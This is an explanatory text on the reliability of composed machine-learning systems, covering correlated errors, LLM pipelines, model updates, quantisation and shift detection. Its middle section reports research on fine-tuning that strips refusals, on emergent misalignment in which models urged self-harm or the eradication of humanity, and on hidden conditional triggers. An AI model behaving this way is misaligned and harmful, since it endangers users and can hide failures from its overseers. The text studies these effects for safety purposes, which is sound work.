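The system's designers expected improvements to the detector to help most, but correcting the ranker helped more. Correcting the activities did not help. The share of satisfactory captions fell by 0.7 points when workers corrected activities alone, and by 1.1 points when they corrected activities in addition to objects. Differences that small could be chance, but the researchers also found a reason why the captions did not improve. The language model often could not form a sensible sentence from the correct activity, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

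On average, the components still combined fairly well. The three separate gains added up to 27.5 points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1 points. Improving a component usually improved the system, but the designers could not tell in advance by how much, or for which photographs it would make the results worse.

### Three components that are each 95% reliable

Suppose a system works only if components A, B and C are all right, and each scored 95% on its own test. If their errors are independent, the system is right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of cases. Without that assumption, the calculation is

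P(all right) = P(A right) × P(B right | A right) × P(C right | A and B right)

The separate tests do not measure the last two factors. Engineers may have tested B on clean, hand-prepared inputs, but in the system B receives A's output. Even when that output is correct, it may differ in length, style or level of detail from the inputs in B's test. Joining components can therefore cause a distribution shift even if the outside world stays the same. If B and C are each right on only 85% of the inputs they now receive, the system's reliability is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 69%.

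The components' errors are probably not independent either, because a dark photograph is hard for both a detector and a ranker. In a chain, such shared errors do no extra harm. If each of the three components were right in 95% of cases inside the system, the system's accuracy would range from 85%, if no two failed on the same case, to 95%, if all three always failed together. A later component can also make up for an earlier mistake, as when a ranker rejects the sentence with the blender. The simple product can therefore be too low as well as too high.

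Shared errors make redundancy less effective. If three components are each right 95% of the time and the system takes their majority answer, it is right 99.3% of the time when their errors are independent. It is still right only 95% of the time if all three make the same mistakes, and the extra components don't help, just as Ariane 5's identical back-up unit didn't.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, but they would agree only 33% of the time if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A model that checks another's work is therefore a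 weaker safeguard than its own accuracy suggests. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

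### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to formulate the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns the weights for its inputs together, so changing one input can change the best weights for all the others. The principle also applies to training settings and data selection.

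Correcting one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose a detector reports half the true probability of disease, and a second program has learned to order a scan when the reported probability reaches 15%, meaning a true risk of 30%. If a team corrects the detector, the second program starts ordering scans at a true risk of 15%. The team may not know that the second program exists. Sculley and colleagues call such programs undeclared consumers, because their builders use a model's output without telling the model's owners.

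Improving one member of a group can also make the group less reliable, if that member's errors start to overlap with another's. Suppose three models vote on 100 cases, and each is wrong on a different five, so the majority is always right. A new version of the first model is wrong on only four cases, but the second model is also wrong on all four. The first model's accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but the group's has fallen from 100% to 96%.

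Retraining the later components does not always fix the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error on its own task (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. Average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one type of car detector and from 34.42 to 27.64 for the same type of pedestrian detector.

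Wu and colleagues explain such results by dividing the later component's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the loss that remains even with the best possible detector, because any detector has to work from the distance model's output. Approximation error arises when the type of detector the engineers chose cannot represent the best one. Estimation error arises when training fails to find the best detector of that type, for example because there is too little training data.

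For cars, the likely cause was upstream error. The new distance model was more accurate nearby but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved, but the training data also included distant pedestrians, whose noisier shapes probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, switching to the new distance model raised the detector's precision from 30.53 to 34.20. In both cases, the distance model's average error was a poor guide because it did not reflect what detection required.

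### Feature interactions

Software engineers met a similar problem, called feature interaction, long before they began combining learned models. Features designed and tested separately can behave unexpectedly when combined. The standard example comes from telephone networks, where call waiting and call forwarding can both respond to the same call on a busy line.

Kästner and colleagues describe a conflict between two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer recognises it. Each plugin does what its developer intended. The developers could have foreseen the conflict if they had known of each other's work, but nobody can check a plugin against every combination of the others.

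Interactions between components are harder to foresee when the components share a physical space. In an automated home, a fan can blow the heater's warm air out of a window that a third device has opened. The heater's maker could not specify its effect on room temperature without knowing the layout of the house and what every other device was doing.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026) gives an example with learned behaviour, a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself in rounds. One version accepted seven changes at once. Each was safe without the other six, but together they reversed the balance between the system's two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds did not restore the balance.

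### Pipelines of language models

Many applications now pass a task through several language-model calls, each with its own role, such as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes what can happen when each stage receives only the previous stage's text. In its example, the first stage gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. A reviewer at the end can check that the report is internally consistent, but cannot check the figure without the accounts.

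Accuracy can fall even if no stage introduces a false statement. For *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran mathematics problems through fixed pipelines on 21 open models. In one arrangement, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also saw the original problem. The biggest difference came from a four-stage pipeline built on gemma-3-12B:

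| How the model received the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Four stages, each seeing only the previous output | 15.0% |
| Four stages, each also seeing the original problem | 55.5% |
| A single call | 79.5% |

Much of the loss came from a reasonable-sounding instruction that told the first stage to list the numerical quantities and the question. Suppose Ann has three times as many apples as Bob, and together they have 24. A list containing "3", "24" and "How many apples does Ann have?" follows the instruction but omits what the 3 means. In a related three-stage pipeline, also asking for "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

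In a control experiment on another set of problems, Bu and colleagues added text with the same layout as the problem but with nearly all its words blanked out. Accuracy did not improve, which ruled out the longer input as the explanation. They also found that when one handover lost information, showing the problem again to the stage after the handover worked better than showing it again to the stage before, for all seven models tested.

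A newer model, gemma-4-12B, solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call but still lost 37 points when the stages were not given the original problem. Two other recent models lost 10 and 22.5 points. All the models had 24 billion parameters or fewer and the main tests were mathematical, so these figures may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, introduced factual errors into six arrangements of agents, including voting and debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when an error entered the input that the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached a single agent. The other agents can often outweigh one misinformed agent, but voting and debate offer much less protection when all the agents start from the same false information.

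The same study also offers some support for analysing a system part by part. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements along the path that messages take to rank conditions by vulnerability. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the path. Predictions of the size of the effect were less reliable. The researchers measured the agents inside the workflow, so the result does not show that testing each agent separately would have been enough.

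Other studies disagree about how much errors build up. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) finds that pipelines without clear roles and checks do worse than one competent model, and that structured handovers recover accuracy. Most of the failures that later stages could not repair began with a faulty plan in the first step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which analysed 260 configurations on six benchmarks, found no clear relation between its measure of error amplification and performance after controlling for other factors. A long chain therefore does not necessarily fail, but its extra stages add work. In the second study, systems that mixed central control with direct exchanges between agents took 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

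*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of agents at work. They concluded that more capable models would not prevent all of these failures, because some come from how people organise the agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundancy and consensus as the remedy, but these will help less if the agents make the same mistakes.

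### Is ordinary software any different?

Kästner and colleagues warn against exaggerating the contrast between learned components and ordinary software. Most software specifications are informal, many omit side effects, and some exist only in the engineers' heads. Interactions within ordinary code can also be disastrous. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. People still divide complex systems into parts because nobody can think about the whole at once. The division is imperfect, but it usually works, as it does with most WordPress plugins.

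This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learned components cannot be combined at all, and the captioning results support it. However, two engineers who disagree about a tax program can usually work out what the specification should have been and fix the code to match, whereas the builders of the captioning system could not do this for the blender. The fact that a system usually works is also a much weaker reason to use it in a car than on a blog.

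Kästner and colleagues recommend methods that engineers already use against feature interactions. One is to test the whole system against its purpose, as well as testing each component. Some of these tests can check behaviour that should hold whatever else is installed. For example, the weather plugin should convert a given post correctly alongside any other plugin, and a driverless car should recognise an obvious traffic light whatever its other components do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that an agent needs new tests after any software update, because the update can change how the whole group behaves.

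Tests cannot cover every combination of components. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, contained 18 learned models in the version that Kästner and colleagues discuss. A team could inspect all 153 pairs of these models for conflicting goals or shared resources, but there are more than 260,000 possible subsets.

Engineers can reduce the number of possible interactions by isolating components. Android, for instance, prevents apps from reading each other's files and makes them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. For learned components, Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting who can use a model's output and keeping a frozen version of it until the team has checked the new one. The frozen version may become out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money.

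Isolating components can keep them from seeing information they need. In the mathematics pipelines, accuracy fell because later stages could not see the original problem. Engineers can avoid this by limiting what a component can change while letting it read the information it needs. For example, a reviewer with read-only access to the company's accounts might catch the false figure but could not corrupt the accounts.

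Engineers can choose a rule in advance for conflicts that remain. If a car's cruise control, emergency brake and map output different speeds, the car can take the lowest. If several Android apps can open a video, the phone lets the user choose. Such rules work even when nobody predicted the particular conflict, but how well each one works depends on the setting. Taking the lowest speed is usually safe, but a faulty component that keeps outputting zero could stop the car on a motorway. Letting the user choose doesn't work when the decision must be made within half a second.

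A system can also learn how to resolve conflicts. Kästner and colleagues point out that the captioning system's ranker already does this when it chooses among sentences built on unreliable words. The ranker may learn to compensate for common mistakes in the other components, but engineers can judge it only by testing it with those components. By contrast, they can state exactly what a rule like "take the lowest speed" requires and check that the car obeys it.

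## What breaks when a shared model is fine-tuned, compressed or replaced?

If a team fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model in a system it has already tested, the old results come from a model the system no longer runs, even if the inputs, users and surrounding software stay the same. The new model may score as well as the original on the old tests but behave differently in conditions those tests did not cover, as happened with the image networks that differed only in their random seed.

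### Harmless training data and lost refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A customer may then fine-tune the model on its own data, which changes the parameters θ by whatever amount Δθ minimises

average loss = −(1/m) × Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is one of the m user messages in the customer's data and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. If the data consist of recipes and business letters, no term in the sum depends on how the model answers a request for help with fraud, so training does not penalize the model if it stops refusing such requests.

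In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on two models of the time. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses rated 5, the most harmful.

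| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers suggest that the model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against training it to refuse. Adding refusal examples to the data helped only partly. With 500 such examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still more than three times the original model's rate, and 1,000 examples did no better.

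Later work has found the same problem in other models, though often a smaller one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in models that use all their parameters for every input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning suppressed these models' refusals but left their internal detection of harmful requests intact, which suggests that refusing is a partly separate skill that training can switch off without removing detection.

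*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other explanations. One is that a safe model's parameters lie in a "safe basin", a region where small changes do little damage, and that fine-tuning pushes them out of it when the best settings for the new task lie elsewhere. The paper also notes that filtering out openly harmful training examples leaves in the harmless ones that weaken refusals. Providers can test the finished model, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety evaluations become less consistent after fine-tuning, so one good result is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

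### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users in the data had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, even when users had not asked for anything harmful. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

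Betley and colleagues used two controls to find out what caused the broad misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so the programming format alone was not responsible. A model trained on examples in which users requested insecure code for educational purposes did not become broadly misaligned on their tests either. This suggested that the intent implied by the data mattered more than the flaws in the code.

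The rate of misbehaviour depended on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original rates were 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate for a varied set of prompts, but even 6% would be too high for a product that answers thousands of people a day.

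### How widely it replicates

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and showed that it does not depend on code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model.

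This is fairly good news for a firm with accurate training data. But a firm that fine-tunes on old customer-service replies may not know how many were wrong, and subtle errors are the hardest to remove.

Schreiber and Goldstein found much less uniform results across 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared a version of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code by asking both to complete 240 neutral sentences. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds, and three more did so with one seed.

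Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67), though that correlation comes mainly from the largest models. Smaller models were also affected when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, and all 12 models gave worse answers on the same test. Some of that decline is just the models repeating what they were trained to do, because the test includes questions about human safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used prompts from outside the training subject and still found misaligned answers in 27% of cases after medical fine-tuning, 35% after financial and 27% after sports.

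A low rate of misaligned answers may also not always reflect malice in the training data. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data about unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses, and models fine-tuned on scatological tastes did so in 4.5%. Another group had reported 4.0% for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Either harmless but odd data can cause the effect too, or the usual scoring counts strange answers as misaligned along with harmful ones.

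Domingues and colleagues try to separate these possibilities with a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They exclude test items on the subject a model was fine-tuned on, record any loss of ability, and compare nearly every fine-tuned model with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls hardly changed, which supports the idea that the bad answers matter. Across eight open models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in different ways. A team that checks only whether its altered model has become toxic could therefore miss that it has become deceptive.

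### Personas or proximity?

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call misaligned personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many directions, each usually active for a recognisable kind of text. One direction, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing activity along this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, the model already represents nasty characters from pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes that representation more active.

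*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open models. Steering a model along a single direction produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text that activates these directions, and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

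Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure is for the network layer with the strongest correlation, so it overstates the relationship, but many other layers showed the same pattern. A model that was simply told to be evil showed no such trend.

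The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. A "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on medical advice closely resembled one from a model trained on financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but had almost nothing in common with one from a model trained on insecure code (−0.04).

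This is good evidence against one universal direction, but it does not refute the toxic persona in GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues found with a different method and in models trained on both code and advice. The two accounts may partly explain different things. Persona directions could describe what changes inside the model, and distance could predict which prompts reveal the change. Distance is more useful for testing an altered model, because it helps testers choose which prompts to try.

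### Remedies that pass the usual tests

Several remedies seem to work. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a model fine-tuned on insecure code by training it on about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during training and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the model's progress on the task and left no significant difference from the secure version. GPT-4o's developer does not give customers access to intermediate versions, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. For models trained on medical advice, however, no early stopping point both kept 90% of the progress on the task and avoided the misalignment.

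Some of these repairs are less reliable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a handful of good examples reversed the damage almost at once, but attributed most of that effect to a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), some of them from the original team, found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can confine the misbehaviour to particular contexts. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

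Mixing ordinary conversation into the insecure code had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the prompt told it to format its answer as a piece of Python text. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations did not remove the effect either. The educational control was also imperfect, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data misbehaved when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

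Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies worthwhile, since they reduce misbehaviour even when a trigger is present. But the standard held-out questions omit the conditions under which the altered model fails. A team that fine-tunes a model for programming should ask its safety questions inside programming prompts as well as in ordinary conversation.

### Compression

Compression is meant to make a model cheaper to run without changing its behaviour. Its most common form, quantisation, stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on cheaper hardware. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.337 becomes 0.3 and 0.352 becomes 0.4. Billions of such roundings slightly shift the model's output probabilities, which can change an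 answer when the two most likely options are nearly tied.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with their 16-bit originals. Across six quantisation methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the method that kept 8 bits per parameter and left the network's intermediate values at 16 bits caused almost no flips.

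The two kinds of flip, right to wrong and wrong to right, cancel out because models are usually less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. This offsets the fact that a right answer can go wrong in several ways, while a wrong one can become right in only one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap in probability between Llama2-70b's top two options was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

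Suppose a model with those rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression makes 30 of those 600 answers wrong and changes about 53 of the other 400. If half of the 53 are now correct, the model gains about 26 correct answers and loses 30. Accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.6%, even though about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity, another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each word of a text:

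perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

If compression raises one log probability by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5, the average stays the same even though both predictions changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely matches the benchmark. But errors can accumulate in longer answers. On school mathematics problems that need several steps, 12% to 30% of results flipped with two common settings, and compressed models with many flips also did significantly worse in open-ended conversation. Larger models had fewer flips, which is somewhat reassuring for users of current models, but the 70-billion-parameter model still had 3% to 8% at 4 bits. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) also argues for tracking whether individual questions stay correct, a measure it calls correctness agreement, so the concern is not limited to the models of 2024.

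### Negative flips

A compressed model should imitate the original, but a replacement should improve on it, so engineers distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips.

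Suppose a firm replaces a model that reads invoices. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and 5% of invoices become newly wrong. Per 100 invoices, the results are:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The gain of two points is the difference between seven positive flips and five negative ones. Of the eight errors that remain, five are on invoices that the old model read correctly. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact:

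negative flip impact = negative flip rate / new error rate = 5% / 8% = 62.5%

If a model with 90% accuracy is replaced by one with 92%, the negative flip rate (the share of inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. If the two models' errors were independent, it would be 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%.

New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. A clerk who knows that the old model misreads one supplier's handwriting checks that supplier's invoices by hand. She has no reason to check the invoices the old model read correctly, so she can miss the new model's errors in them. Another program may also have learned to correct the old model's mistakes, and its corrections can introduce errors when the model changes.

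The rate of negative flips, where an updated model does worse on a case than the old one, varies widely. *MUSCLE* (2024) found a maximum rate of more than 60% across updates of open language models such as Llama and Phi. Rates were high for dialogue summarisation partly because summaries were given a continuous score, so even a trivial drop can count as a flip. On multiple-choice questions, the rate for one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 was about 10%. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

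*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates of open models from four families, looking at questions the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Asked about the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 correctly answered "blue whale", but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". Some of these new errors were on questions the old model had answered confidently, especially in harder tasks. No single signal predicted the errors across all kinds of task, so a team that rechecks only low-confidence answers will miss some.

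Counting flips in a language model also requires a baseline, because many models' answers vary from run to run. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each case right on any attempt, two runs will show 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8% "negative flips" without any update. Running the old model twice shows how much of the measured rate comes from this variation.

### Compatible updates and their cost

Developers can train a new model to keep answering correctly where the old one did. *MUSCLE* does this by adding a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the new model. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut the negative flip rate, the share of cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, from about 10.3% to 6.1%. The new model kept most, but not always all, of its accuracy gain. The method helped most when the old and new models performed about equally well,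 which is also when negative flips were most frequent.

Adding categories to a classifier can also cause errors on the old ones. If a wildlife model that knows wolves has to learn coyotes as well, it needs a new boundary close to the wolves, and it misclassifies some wolves as a result. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes such flips to shrinking margins between classes, and tries to preserve the old classes' margins during training. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the idea of negative flips to robustness, since an updated model can be fooled by particular deliberately altered inputs that the old model resisted.

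All these methods need extra training, and a model that stays too close to its predecessor may inherit its mistakes. The methods also require access to the training process, which firms that rent a model over the internet usually lack. These firms have to accept the new version as it is and adapt their own prompts, checks and software.

### Moves that the user did not choose

A firm that uses a hosted model may not be able to decline an update, because it can use a version only for as long as the provider keeps running it. Once the provider sets a retirement date, the firm has to switch by then, even if the replacement is no better for its purposes or the firm hasn't finished testing it.

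Retiring a model is hardest on firms that have customised it. Fine-tuned parameters do not fit the model's successor, so the firm has to repeat the fine-tuning, which risks weakening the new model's refusals and alignment. Cut-offs, prompts and rules for extracting answers may need adjusting too. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the exact file indefinitely, but it has to pay for the hardware and misses the improvements in newer models. If it compresses the model to save money, it also has to check how many answers change.

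When a model is about to be retired, the most useful thing a firm can have is a set of its own past cases with known correct answers. While the old model is still available, the firm can run both versions on these cases and read each negative flip, meaning a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. After the retirement date, it can still measure the new model's accuracy, but it can't tell which errors are new unless it saved the old model's answers.

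## Can a system tell that it has left its operating conditions?

A firm usually knows in advance when a provider will retire a model, but most changes in operating conditions come without notice. When a technician adjusts a scanner or a new illness reaches the wards, the pneumonia detector keeps returning probabilities as before. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, whereas ordinary software often stops or reports an error when an input has the wrong type. Engineers have therefore looked for signals that could trigger an alarm.

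### Signals from a single input

The cheapest signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the detector gives an X-ray a raw score of 3 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy", its confidence is 95%. Engineers could send every image with a confidence below 80% to a radiologist, but this check can miss images unlike those the network was built for, such as an X-ray of a foot. The sum in the formula covers only the network's own classes, so the probabilities of "ill" and "healthy" still add up to 1 for the foot, and one of them can be above 80%.

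Another signal is the distance between a new input and the training examples. An intermediate layer of the network turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), and engineers measure how far this list is from that of the nearest training image:

d(x) = min over i of ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

Developers might set the alarm at a distance that only 1% of held-out images exceed, which means accepting about one false alarm per 100 familiar images. The method fails if the feature map φ discards the information that distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For example, training a network only to separate ill lungs from healthy ones does not require it to place an image of a foot far from both.

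Engineers can also retrain the model several times with different random seeds and compare the answers, since copies that agree on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five copies give an X-ray probabilities of pneumonia of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.14. The average of 0.67 is a useful warning that the first copy alone would not have given. A method called dropout imitates this with less computation by running the same image through a single network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averaging the results. Neither method helps if all the copies rely on the same shortcut, because they will then give the same wrong answer.

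### Statistical tests on batches

A single odd X-ray may just be an odd X-ray, so a hospital can also compare a whole batch of recent inputs with a batch from the source setting. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number per input, such as the detector's probability of pneumonia. F(z) is the share of a batch with a value of z or less, and the test uses the largest gap between the two batches:

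Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

In the earlier example of two clinics, the detector flagged 26% of X-rays at one and 11.6% at the other, a gap of 0.144 at the cut-off. With 100 X-rays from each clinic, chance alone produces gaps of up to about 0.19 in 95% of comparisons, so this gap would not trigger an alarm. With 1,000 from each, the limit is about 0.06, and the test detects the shift easily.

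Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on sets of small images of digits and objects, which they altered with noise, rotation, missing classes and other changes. The best overall method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separately to a classifier's output probability for each of the ten classes. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the researchers made the significance threshold for each test ten times as strict. The table shows how often this method detected a shift.

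| Size of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A popular alternative is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This method did badly with 100 images or fewer but improved with more.

A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. The tests found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Many of the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which hardly affects a classifier. In another experiment, the source and target images showed objects from different ranges of angles. The tests detected this too, but the classifier lost no accuracy. A hospital that processes thousands of X-rays a week could therefore get frequent alarms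 about medically unimportant differences.

### Confidence as the shift grows

An ideal model would become less confident at the same rate as it became less accurate. Researchers often measure the mismatch by the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups B by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups:

calibration error = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

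Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 80% right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and it gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration error changes under shift. They tested networks on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity, and on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Recalibrating a network by temperature scaling worked well on the ordinary test but much less well under strong distortion, and on the advertising data it made the probabilities worse. When networks trained on digits received images from a different collection, most methods still gave high confidence.

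Averaging retrained copies worked best in most of the experiments, and five copies provided most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

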